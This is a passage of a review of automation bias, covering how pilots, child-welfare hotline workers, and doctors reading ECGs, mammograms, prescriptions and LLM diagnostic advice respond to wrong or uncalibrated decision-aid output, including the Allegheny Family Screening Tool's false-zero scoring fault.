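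The researchers picked the Cheyenne case because the software would do badly on it, but unlike in an ordinary planted-error study, the software produced the bad route by its normal method from realistic weather data. Nobody showed that the forecast was false, but it lacked a margin of error, and the software could not have used one. Pilots who checked the eastern route against the forecast would have found that it looked fine, since the software had used the same forecast. The evidence against the route was their own knowledge of Texas storms. Some dispatchers now face a faster version of this task, using AI software that searches weather and congestion data for better routes, as Kwon reported in *Aerospace America*.

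### Reporting a condition or commanding an action

Ice on an aircraft reduces lift and can cause a stall, and it is hard for pilots to detect. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing a "smart icing system" to detect it, surveyed regional airline pilots. Of the 386 who replied, 93% said they relied mainly on looking for ice. But a pilot cannot see the tailplane, sees little at night, and looks for ice only after suspecting it. An aid could use measurements that the crew can't easily interpret, such as small changes in how the aircraft responds to its controls.

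Such an aid could use a status display or a command display. A status display reports the condition, such as ice on the tail, and leaves the crew to decide on the response. A command display recommends the response, so the crew does not have to work it out from a diagnosis. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested both displays with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. The researchers varied whether the aid's information was accurate.

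Accurate information helped with either display. With inaccurate information, pilots handled the ice worse than pilots with no aid, especially when they used the command display or the icing condition was unfamiliar. Pilots normally recover from a stalled wing by lowering the nose and from a stalled tailplane by raising it, so a crew that acts on the wrong diagnosis can make the stall worse, while a crew with no diagnosis may at least be cautious. With a status display, the pilot still has to choose a response and has some chance of noticing that the diagnosis does not fit the way the aircraft is flying.

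Sarter and Schroeder advised designers to prefer status displays in high-risk work unless they can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. That advice is stricter than their results justify. Like the aid in Skitka's simulator, an imperfect display is still worth having if its total benefit when it is right exceeds its total harm when it is wrong. Each error does more harm with a command display, so it needs better data to be worth having, but it could still be the better choice if correct commands save enough time. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment had nine pilots in each group, too few to measure these effects precisely.

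It was also a planted-error study, so it gives no estimate of how often a real icing sensor would be wrong.

More recent work has explored ways to support people before giving them an answer. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), 32 professional pilots decided where to divert an aircraft using recommendations, continuous support for assessing the situation during the flight, or both. Continuous support helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, though this benefit was easily disrupted. Combining it with recommendations made their decisions faster. These results are encouraging for status displays, but the study compared forms of support and did not test what happens when the underlying information is unreliable.

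### Telling people how reliable the aid is

A pilot who knows that an aid is right 80% of the time still doesn't know whether to believe it at a given moment. In McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with a decision aid for icing, in a simulator that moved like an aircraft. Half learned only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence. Taylor, in slides on calibrating trust, describes this display as showing both the current level of confidence and its recent trend.

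The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls and estimated its accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not have the effect they wanted. They could check that response against the aircraft's reaction, which came within seconds and did not depend on the aid. Many users of decision aids lack such a check. Doctors seldom get feedback that fast, so the advantage that McGuirl and Sarter found may not carry over to medicine.

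A single reliability figure can still be useful when the cases are much alike. Some combat identification systems send a radio query to a target and identify it as a friend if its transponder answers. If there is no answer, the soldier sees "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a broken transponder. In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 people a simulated aid of this kind, varied its reliability, and told half of them what the reliability was. Those who were told adjusted their decisions to it more appropriately. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson later tested ways of showing the reliability on the display. A single figure is adequate for this task if every target that doesn't answer is equally likely to be a friend, but it would mislead a soldier facing a unit whose transponders had all just failed.

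People sometimes work out an aid's reliability without any display. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), more than 400 people drilled for oil in an online game, with an aid that suggested where to drill. The researchers made some versions of the aid less accurate by moving its suggestions away from the promising spots. Players generally relied on the aid about as much as its accuracy warranted, but their answers about how acceptable it was depended less on its accuracy than their behavior did. They drilled 25 wells on each of three maps and saw each well's yield immediately. The people in Jones and colleagues' experiment needed this sort of feedback to learn that their assistant was wrong.

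Where feedback is slow, a general warning may help a little. In Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues' *Check the box!* (2023), people chose job applicants using a dashboard that analyzed the applications. Beforehand, some read general information about the system, some read that it could make errors, and some read that they were responsible for the decision. Only those warned about errors checked more thoroughly. This agrees with the simulator experiments, in which training about automation errors had some effect and an attempt to make pilots feel accountable had none.

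The evidence that the extra checking improved decisions is weaker. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is only a correlation, and conscientious people may both check more and choose better. People who had read about errors rated their own decisions more highly. Kupfer and colleagues also varied how much the dashboard summarized the data. They recommended less summarized data because people with highly summarized data spent less time on that part of the dashboard. Those people may have thought less about the data, or the summary may have been quicker to read.

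### Deciding when to show the information

If a prediction helps in some cases and does harm in others, the designer could show it only where it helps. For a case with visible features *x*, let *r*₀(*x*) be the chance that a person errs without the extra information and *r*₁(*x*) the chance with it. The value of the information is then *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*). *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy shows the information only where this value is positive, starting with the highest values and stopping at the budget limit.

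Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without help, so the researchers estimated the two error rates from cases that different people had judged with and without it. A policy based on bad estimates can do worse than never showing anything, though they proved a limit on how much worse. In two user studies, their policy did at least as well as letting people choose when to see the information. The advantage varied between tasks, and further analysis suggested that people followed advice less when it appeared automatically than when they asked for it. In the flight-planning experiment, by contrast, about as many pilots took the poor route when it appeared automatically as when they could request a route.

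Suppose that, in the first section's worked example, a person who is right 75% of the time always follows the aid when she sees its answer. On sound records, seeing the answer cuts her error rate from 25% to 5%, a value of 20 percentage points. On corrupt records, it raises her error rate from 25% to 50%, a value of −25 points. The policy would hide the answer on corrupt records if something in *x* indicated which ones they were. Without such a sign, the policy could use only the average value, 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 25 = 11 points. Because this average is positive, the policy would show the answer every time, including on corrupt records.

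### Why confidence does not measure the input

Confidence displays have the same weakness. A model computes how likely an answer is from the data it receives and cannot check those data against the facts. Software that reads Monday's normal kidney test can therefore show high confidence in the standard dose on Wednesday, even if the patient's kidney function has changed since the test. In the worked example, an aid that showed 95% confidence every time would be right in only 86% of cases.

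Engineers can calibrate an aid by comparing its displayed confidence with past results and adjusting it until the aid is right in 86% of the cases marked 86%. But if a calibrated aid shows 86% on every record, its users still can't tell which cases to take over. To get the improvement to 91% in the earlier example, the confidence has to drop on the corrupt records in particular. It may drop if the corruption makes the data look strange, for instance if a sensor reports an impossible airspeed, but not if a sensor is stuck at a plausible value, because that reading looks normal.

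Bragg and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the severity of aircraft icing from many measurements and ran it on 230 simulated flights. Its error exceeded 1% of the difference between a clean aircraft and a typically iced one only 0.31% of the time. But further analysis showed that this performance depended mainly on accurate readings of the forces on the hinges of the control surfaces, and they cautioned that a real aircraft might not supply readings that good. A second network, trained without those readings, was less precise, but its error exceeded 10% only 0.1% of the time. The aid could therefore work without the hinge data if its designers planned for that. The comparison did not test what happens when a network that has learned to depend on good hinge data receives bad data.

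The same project contains part of a remedy. Bragg and colleagues estimated icing from the aircraft's response to disturbances, which works better when it is moving about, and from its steady flight, which works better in calm air. They also gave the network measures of how much the aircraft was moving, so that it could weight each source appropriately. These measures describe the condition of the input, separately from what the input implies about ice. A clinical aid could similarly use the age of a blood test or a warning that two records disagree.

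### Less effort, and still too little weight on the answer

People may use an AI's confidence badly even when it is well calibrated. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a probability that each statement was true. When that probability was near 0% or 100%, people put less effort into research, but they also gave the probability too little weight and were right less often than if they had followed it.

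Those findings are compatible, because a person can do less research and still put too much faith in what she finds. Agarwal and colleagues traced most of the underweighting to overconfidence in people's own information; people responded to the AI's probabilities about as strongly as they should have. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, or odds of 19 to 1, and a quick search turns up evidence that is three times as likely if the statement is false. The odds should fall to about 6 to 1, or 86%, so the person should still answer "true". If she treats the evidence as thirty times as likely, the odds fall below even, and she wrongly concludes that the statement is probably false. The drop in effort mattered less because it only slightly reduced the quality of people's own information.

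Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design a policy in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the uncertain ones after seeing the AI's probability. A further experiment tested this policy and four others, and their accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the researchers' predictions. Hiding the AI's probability in the uncertain cases made no detectable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases appropriately between the AI and people. When people had to make every decision, showing them the probability helped significantly, and a signal with three levels worked about as well as an exact number.

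The researchers also estimated the results for a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy would send people far fewer cases than before, though still a substantial share, and would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide every case.

For fact-checking, this is a good argument for automation, but only if the AI's probabilities are calibrated for the cases it will decide. If a database stops updating, the aid can keep reporting high confidence while its accuracy falls, and the policy would keep assigning it those cases because they look easy. In the worked example, an aid that showed 95% on every record would decide every case alone, and nobody with independent evidence would look at the 20 corrupt records in every 100.

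## Wrong risk scores at a child welfare hotline

For two and a half years, a decision aid at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave workers risk scores computed partly from values that were wrongly set to zero. The errors were accidental, and the workers were handling real calls. The county disclosed the fault and let outside researchers study the workers' decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined whether the workers followed the wrong scores.

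### From a phone call to a score

When someone reports a concern about a child, hotline staff decide whether the county should investigate the family. In Allegheny County, staff must investigate some allegations, including physical and sexual abuse (Allegheny County Department of Human Services [DHS], 2024), but they have discretion over many others, such as neglect. Their mistakes can leave a child in danger or put a family through an unnecessary investigation.

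The worker hears the caller's account and can search a county system for records on the people involved. The system combines child welfare, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioral health records, which contain hundreds of data elements, too many to weigh systematically on every call. In August 2016 the county therefore introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses them into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest).

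The first version of the tool had two models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. The software converted both estimates for every child in the report to the 20-point scale and showed the worker only the highest score. If two siblings had placement scores of 9 and 17 and re-referral scores of 15 and 12, the worker saw 17.

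A placement score of 18 or more for any child also produced a "mandatory" flag. A worker could still recommend against investigating, but a supervisor had to approve the recommendation.

### Zeros in place of histories

The errors arose because some of the live database queries that supplied the models returned zero for counts and yes-or-no items that were not zero. A parent with several earlier reports could therefore enter the calculation as a parent with none. The software was filling in missing input with zero, an ordinary value for such items, and the workers saw only the final score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the workers did not know about the problem. The county fixed it in February 2019, shortly after rolling out the tool's second version in December 2018 (Allegheny County DHS, 2019).

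Researchers later recalculated the scores from the right data. The table compares the score that workers saw with the corrected score, using counts from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a reanalysis by the original team, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022).

| Score that workers saw | Referrals | Flag wrongly absent | Flag wrongly present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 (53%) | 1,682 | 1 |
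| Correct | 2,458 (22%) | 223 | 7 |
| Too high | 2,652 (24%) | 53 | 33 |
| All | 10,946 | 1,958 | 41 |

The flag could be wrong even when the score was correct, because the flag depended only on the placement model. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have had a flag, 69% did not. False zeros mostly lowered the scores, which makes sense because they erase a family's history.

Most of the errors were small. Even among the referrals that should have had a flag, only 10% had a score that was off by more than five points. Some of the differences were also not caused by the false zeros. For example, after the call, staff sometimes changed their view of which adult was the alleged perpetrator, and the recalculation used the later information.

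### What the workers did

De-Arteaga and colleagues analyzed 11,802 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017. They left out reports that had no score, that the law required the county to investigate, or that involved families already under investigation. They first checked that workers were using the tool. The county investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it adopted the tool, probably because it investigates as many as it has staff for. But among referrals whose corrected score called for a flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

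Workers relied on more than the displayed score when deciding which referrals to investigate. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose risk the score understated and about 30% of the rest. The findings tended to support their decisions. Of the families investigated in this band, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose risk was understated, compared with 15% of the others. Referrals that should have had a flag were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score the worker saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

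When the displayed score was too high, however, workers investigated about as often as when the same score was correct, except in the highest band, where they investigated less often. The county investigated 66% of all referrals that displayed a mandatory flag, and 57% of those that displayed it wrongly.

De-Arteaga and colleagues took this gap as a sign that workers were overriding mistaken flags, but the evidence is weak. The reanalysis had only 41 wrongly flagged referrals, and 57% of a group of about that size has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. The comparison is also the wrong test for automation bias. Wrongly flagged families were at lower risk than other flagged families, so workers should have investigated fewer of them. The comparison doesn't show whether the flag led workers to investigate families they would otherwise have left alone.

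Fogliato and colleagues found weak evidence that mistaken flags made investigations more likely. After they adjusted for the corrected score and the type of allegation, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with a mistaken flag as without one, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. With so few cases, the result did not meet the team's standard for statistical significance. If the effect is real, it may have little to do with trust in the tool, since a worker who doubted a flag still had to persuade a supervisor.

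Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that overstated scores were "sticky" because understated risk may be easier to recognize, or because staff may prefer an unnecessary investigation to missing a child in danger. The first reason seems plausible given how the fault worked. A worker who sees a low score beside a long history of reports has a concrete reason to doubt the score, but nothing so definite would show that a 12 should have been a 7. The second reason would depend on the job. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing calculation errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high and follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offenses, the reverse of the pattern at the hotline.

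### Correcting an error without noticing it

The workers may not have caught the tool's mistakes, because a worker who never looked at the score would have produced much the same result. If two families both have a displayed score of 12 but one should have had a 17, that family probably has a more worrying record, and the call about it may be more worrying too. Anyone who pays attention to the record or the call will investigate that family more often, even without suspecting that the score is wrong.

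There is some evidence that child welfare workers ignore scores in this range. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. If the Allegheny workers behaved similarly, the gap between 60% and 30% in the 11-to-15 band mainly shows that a score in that band did not matter much to them.

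The fault also did not affect families at random, because a false zero can only change the data of a family that has something other than zero on file. Fogliato and colleagues compared referrals with the same *corrected* score and found that the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. If workers had only undone the error, the odds would have been equal, so the families with understated scores must have differed in some other way. The county later offered them services more often, so they were probably at higher risk than even their corrected scores indicated.

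The best comparison would be with decisions about similar families before the tool existed. The researchers could not make it, because nobody managed to reproduce the glitch and work out which earlier referrals it would have affected.

Cheng and Chouldechova partly separated these explanations. They found that workers were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral whose score was understated than a correctly scored one with the same displayed score. The difference fell to 12 points when they compared referrals with similar allegations, numbers and ages of people, months and supervisors. Much of the apparent correction therefore reflects ordinary features of the case that any competent worker would consider.

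The wrong scores may still have done harm. Among experienced workers, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a rise of about 0.8 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, for otherwise similar referrals. If the score caused that rise, a score five points too low made an investigation about four percentage points less likely. Displayed scores were about one point too low on average, so the fault could have changed the decision in between 100 and 200 of the 14,475 referrals in this part of the study. This rough estimate may be too high, because the score also reflects things in the record that workers would have noticed anyway.

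### Why access to the original records helped

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' performance partly to information other than the score. The false zeros arose as data passed from the county's records to the model. The records were correct, and workers could open them through a separate program. Workers had also heard the call, including tone and details that the score did not capture.

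The score and the worker drew on the same records by different routes, and only the score's route was broken, so the fault did not become a common-cause error. If the records had been wrong, for example because a clerk had attached another man's conviction to a father's file, the worker and the model would have shared the error.

People also need time to use the records and a reason to open them. A hotline worker spent 25 to 35 minutes on a typical call, including the report to the supervisor, while the students in Skitka's simulator had only seconds to respond to a gauge. When the aid did not flag an event, the students had to notice it themselves. Hotline workers received reports whether the scores were high or low, and had to make a decision about each one.

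The order in which staff worked may also have mattered. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed the hotline's staff for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They report that a worker gathered information and made a recommendation before running the tool, then passed everything to a supervisor, who made the final decision. Workers who followed this order formed a view before seeing the score, unlike the pilots in the previous section, who saw the computer's route at the start. Cheng and Chouldechova, however, describe workers as seeing the score before making a recommendation. If practice varied, the order of the steps may explain part of what De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the records.

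Teams in a field experiment with a similar tool elsewhere followed a comparable order. Someone read the full allegation aloud before anyone looked at the score, and the team then talked until it reached a unanimous decision (*Better Together?*, 2025).

The Allegheny tool did not show the data behind its score. De-Arteaga and colleagues see both a benefit and a risk in showing it. If the screen had listed "earlier reports: 0", a worker who had just read about four earlier reports might have exposed the fault within weeks. But workers might instead have trusted the list and stopped opening the records, which would have removed the safeguard. The outcome probably depends on the order of work, since a person who has already read the file can check the list against it.

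An Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center reported that families and their lawyers were not allowed to know the scores. They might have spotted errors in the underlying records, but they had no chance to question the scores.

### Workers who learned the job with the tool

Many of the hotline's workers had made these decisions for years without a score, so they had practice reading the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova studied this question using data on 76 workers: 11 senior workers who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived, 16 junior workers who started afterwards and handled at least 300, and 49 others, mostly temporary staff.

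Junior workers' decisions followed the score a little more closely than senior workers' did. Each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in the chance that a junior worker would investigate, compared with 0.8 for a senior worker. But junior workers coped with the fault just as well. When a score without a mandatory flag was too low, workers were more likely to investigate than when the score was correct, by 14 percentage points among senior workers, 15 among junior workers and 14 among the rest.

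That is only partly reassuring about new staff. The data on wrong scores end in July 2018, so they include no junior worker who had used the tool for more than two years. These workers also had colleagues who had learned the job without it, and a supervisor reviewed their recommendations. An office where nobody remembers working without a score might do worse, and child welfare agencies have high staff turnover. Cheng and Chouldechova measured how closely decisions followed the scores, not whether the decisions were good. They recommend training that preserves the older workers' knowledge.

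### Race, disability and old records

The fault also distorted the evidence on racial bias, making a disparity that came largely from the software look like bias by the workers. At the same displayed score, workers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral about Black children than one about white children. However, the tool had understated the risk more often for Black children and overstated it more often for white children. Once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the direction of the error, the difference fell to 0.2 points. The system as a whole could still be biased, because the county investigated a larger share of referrals about Black children, and the records that feed the model may reflect past discrimination.

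Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9 percentage points with the workers and would have been 20 with the tool alone. Fogliato and colleagues, who compared Black children with all others, also found a gap of 9 points with the workers but estimated a gap of 15 for the tool alone. Both estimates come from the period of the false zeros, and both assume a policy of letting the tool decide alone, which the county says it has never used.

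The tool was better than the workers at predicting the outcomes its designers had chosen, but the interviews suggest that workers weren't trying to predict those outcomes. They considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. GroupLens' blog post on the study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), describes a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today."

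Old records of this kind are a harder problem than the false zeros. The prison term really happened, so the input has no error to correct, and a worker who opens the original file will find the same entry the model used. If the score is misleading, it is because of how much weight the model gives to the past. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2023), which examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union, raised this concern about disability, reporting that the ACLU and the US Justice Department worried that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. Checking the source does not help such a parent unless the worker also asks whether the entry still matters.

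### The tool in 2026

The county still uses the tool. Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* states that the score supports professional judgment and does not replace it. The county's summary of outside research, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, describes staff as using the score "with caution". It also reports an estimate that the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children's rates of removal from home after an investigation, from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

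In a paper accepted by a journal in May 2026, Katherine Rittenhouse and co-authors likewise found that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening and removals. Fogliato and colleagues had found no effect on disparities in screening. The two teams used different methods, and their disagreement is unresolved.

The concern about disability has reached a federal court. A couple with disabilities allege that the county took their child because of those disabilities, and by April 2026 a judge had refused to dismiss their lawsuit, according to the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2026), a campaign group that opposes the tool. The defendants are all people, but the group expects the tool's role to come up if the case goes to trial.

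## Machine readings of heart traces, scans and prescriptions

Hotline workers could check a score by opening the family's records in a separate program. An electrocardiogram (ECG) machine usually gives the doctor the trace together with its suggested diagnosis, so the evidence is easier to reach. Even so, doctors leave many of the machine's wrong diagnoses uncorrected.

### How a false reading arises

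An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the limbs and chest. It can reveal atrial fibrillation, in which the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting in a steady rhythm. On the trace, the beats come at irregular intervals, and the P wave, a small bump that normally precedes each beat, is missing. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

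*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) says the software probably detects atrial fibrillation by looking for an irregular rhythm and missing P waves, though the team knew of no detailed published account of how it works. Both signs can have other causes. An early extra beat makes the rhythm irregular, and movement or electrical noise can hide the P waves or add false ones. On one trace, the software mistook the movements of a patient's left leg for atrial flutter, a related disorder that also calls for anticoagulants. A careful reader could have caught the mistake, because the false waves did not appear in lead I, which compares the two arms. Misplaced electrodes also distort the trace. If a nurse swaps the two arm electrodes, lead I comes out upside down, and a healthy heart can look diseased.

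Lindow and colleagues rechecked the traces of 988 Swedish primary care patients whom software had labeled with atrial fibrillation or flutter, and found that 89 of the labels (9%) were wrong. About half of the 89 misread traces contained extra beats, which the electrodes had recorded accurately, so the software was at fault. Nine traces had major interference and 27 had minor interference. Cleaner recordings might have prevented some of these errors, but it is hard to tell how many because the team graded signal quality only on the misread traces. Interference affected 40% of those, and if it was just as common in the correctly read traces, it would explain very few of the errors.

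### What happened to the patients

In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) reread 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients whom software had labeled with atrial fibrillation, and found that 382 of the patients had received a false reading. For 92 of these patients (24%), the doctor who ordered the ECG did not correct the reading. Doctors gave 39 patients (10%) needless treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the heart's rhythm. They also ordered unnecessary tests for 90 patients and gave 43 a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation.

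The 39 patients who were treated needlessly made up 10% of those with a false reading, 42% of those whose doctor left the error uncorrected, and less than 4% of everyone the software had labeled. The risk to a typical labeled patient was therefore small, but needless treatment was quite likely once a doctor had accepted a false reading.

The Swedish doctors corrected fewer errors than those in the hospital study. They accepted the false reading in 36 (47%) of the 77 misread cases in which their own interpretation was on file. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need, though none had a major bleed on record. Skill at reading ECGs probably explains part of the difference between the studies, since the diagnosis was corrected in all nine cases in which the primary care doctor consulted a cardiologist.

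Neither study shows that the computer's reading caused the doctors' mistakes, because some doctors might have misread the trace without it. Both studies started from traces that the software had labeled with a disorder, so they could not count the disorders it missed. Those misses matter because some researchers have suggested that doctors should read only the ECGs that the machine marks as abnormal. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* warns against this and reports 28 traces on which the software missed a disturbance in how the electrical signal travels through the heart. Under the proposed rule, a doctor would see such a trace only if the software had flagged something else on it.

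Many clinicians say they distrust these readings. In the interviews for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, one called them "wildly inaccurate", and several had learned as students or junior doctors to ignore them. One remembered an ECG that the machine had labelled as a serious type of heart attack, though the clinician could find no sign of it on the trace. Bogun and Lindow studied different doctors, but the contrast suggests that people who distrust the readings may still not check them.

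### What the computer's reading changes

To measure how a computer's reading affects doctors' own readings, researchers need a comparison with doctors who read similar traces without one. Tsai and colleagues made this comparison in a 2003 randomized trial, which Lindow and colleagues describe. Hospital doctors in training read two equally difficult sets of ECGs. One group had the computer's readings for the first set only, and the other for the second set only. Two cardiologists judged which of the computer's readings were correct.

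Correct computer readings raised the doctors' accuracy from 53% to 68%, while wrong ones lowered it from 57% to 48%.

A wrong reading can also affect treatment without affecting the diagnosis. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave a short case and an ECG to 105 doctors in training. A wrong computer reading raised from 10% to 30% the share who recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, but did not change how they interpreted the trace. An experiment that scored only their diagnoses would have missed this harm. Perhaps the doctors doubted the computer but still thought it safer to act.

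### Planted errors in mammograms and prescriptions

The best-known figures on automation bias in medicine come from studies that plant errors in the advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis.

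| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the drop in the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% reflects both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice. If they would have been right 60% of the time without advice, for example, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. Sánchez adds that real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on these ratings.

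In another experiment in the review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These misses were omission errors, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. Eye-tracking showed that the readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were incorrect, which suggests that the missing prompts affected where they looked, not just whether they took in what they saw.

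*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, whose overall results are in the first section, used planted errors to study both missed problems and false alarms. Lyell and colleagues had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine fictitious patients. Each patient's list of drugs included one that would be dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software correctly warned about it. In others the software missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one, and the rest had no alerts.

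| Share of scenarios in which the student | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous prescription | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Withheld a safe drug (the one with the false alarm, where there was one) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them against a drug reference, which they could open from the alert itself. Interruptions and longer lists of drugs made no detectable difference. People in Parasuraman's flight simulator caught failures very well when they had nothing else to do. But these students relied on the alerts too much even when prescribing was their only task, so automation bias does not require a heavy workload.

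### A real model on unfamiliar images

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used the real errors of a working model. They trained it to find tumor cells in one set of breast cancer images, then tested people with images from that set and two others, one of which showed colorectal cancer. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Nothing was wrong with the images, so the errors came from the model. A laboratory could have the same problem if it used software developed on another hospital's slides.

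Twenty-eight pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI model's estimates to consult. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a wrong prediction led someone to change an answer they had got right alone. In 29 others, a correct prediction led the person to fix a mistake. By this count the model did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought estimates closer to the true percentage on average. Both results are possible because most changes did not cross the 25% line.

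This 7% and the mammogram results have different denominators, so comparing them doesn't show that pathologists are much better at resisting bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all 560 estimates, including those for which the model was right, while Dratsch's figures for wrong advice cover only the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. The 7% may also be too high, because nobody repeated the task without the model. Someone who first estimated 24% could easily say 27% two weeks later for no particular reason.

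For half of the images, a countdown gave people ten seconds. People abandoned a correct judgment because of the model's answer equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases in each condition. Their resulting answers missed the true percentage by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but the researchers did not test this difference for significance because there were so few cases. There was firmer evidence that people moved closer to the model's answer under time pressure. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the model) to 1 (adopting its answer).

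### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

A language model gives its advice in fluent prose, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial from 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half of the doctors received the model's unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

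Doctors with the flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points. Because the first group's average includes three cases with sound advice, the loss on the flawed cases was probably about 28 points.

As Sánchez points out, every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result does not show whether the training helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show that flawed advice was worse than no advice. The doctors had a complete case description to check the advice against, whereas patients who consult a chatbot may leave out important symptoms.

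People may treat a machine's bad advice much like a person's. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried warning doctors about particular cases. Seventy-two doctors trained in using AI had access to advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical rating of the advice with a colored traffic light. The rating averaged the scores of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

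The worked example in the first section needed this type of warning, which singles out the doubtful cases. Like a confidence display, it would help less with faulty input, because the models producing the rating would presumably use a false test result just as ChatGPT would.

### Ambiguous images and experienced readers

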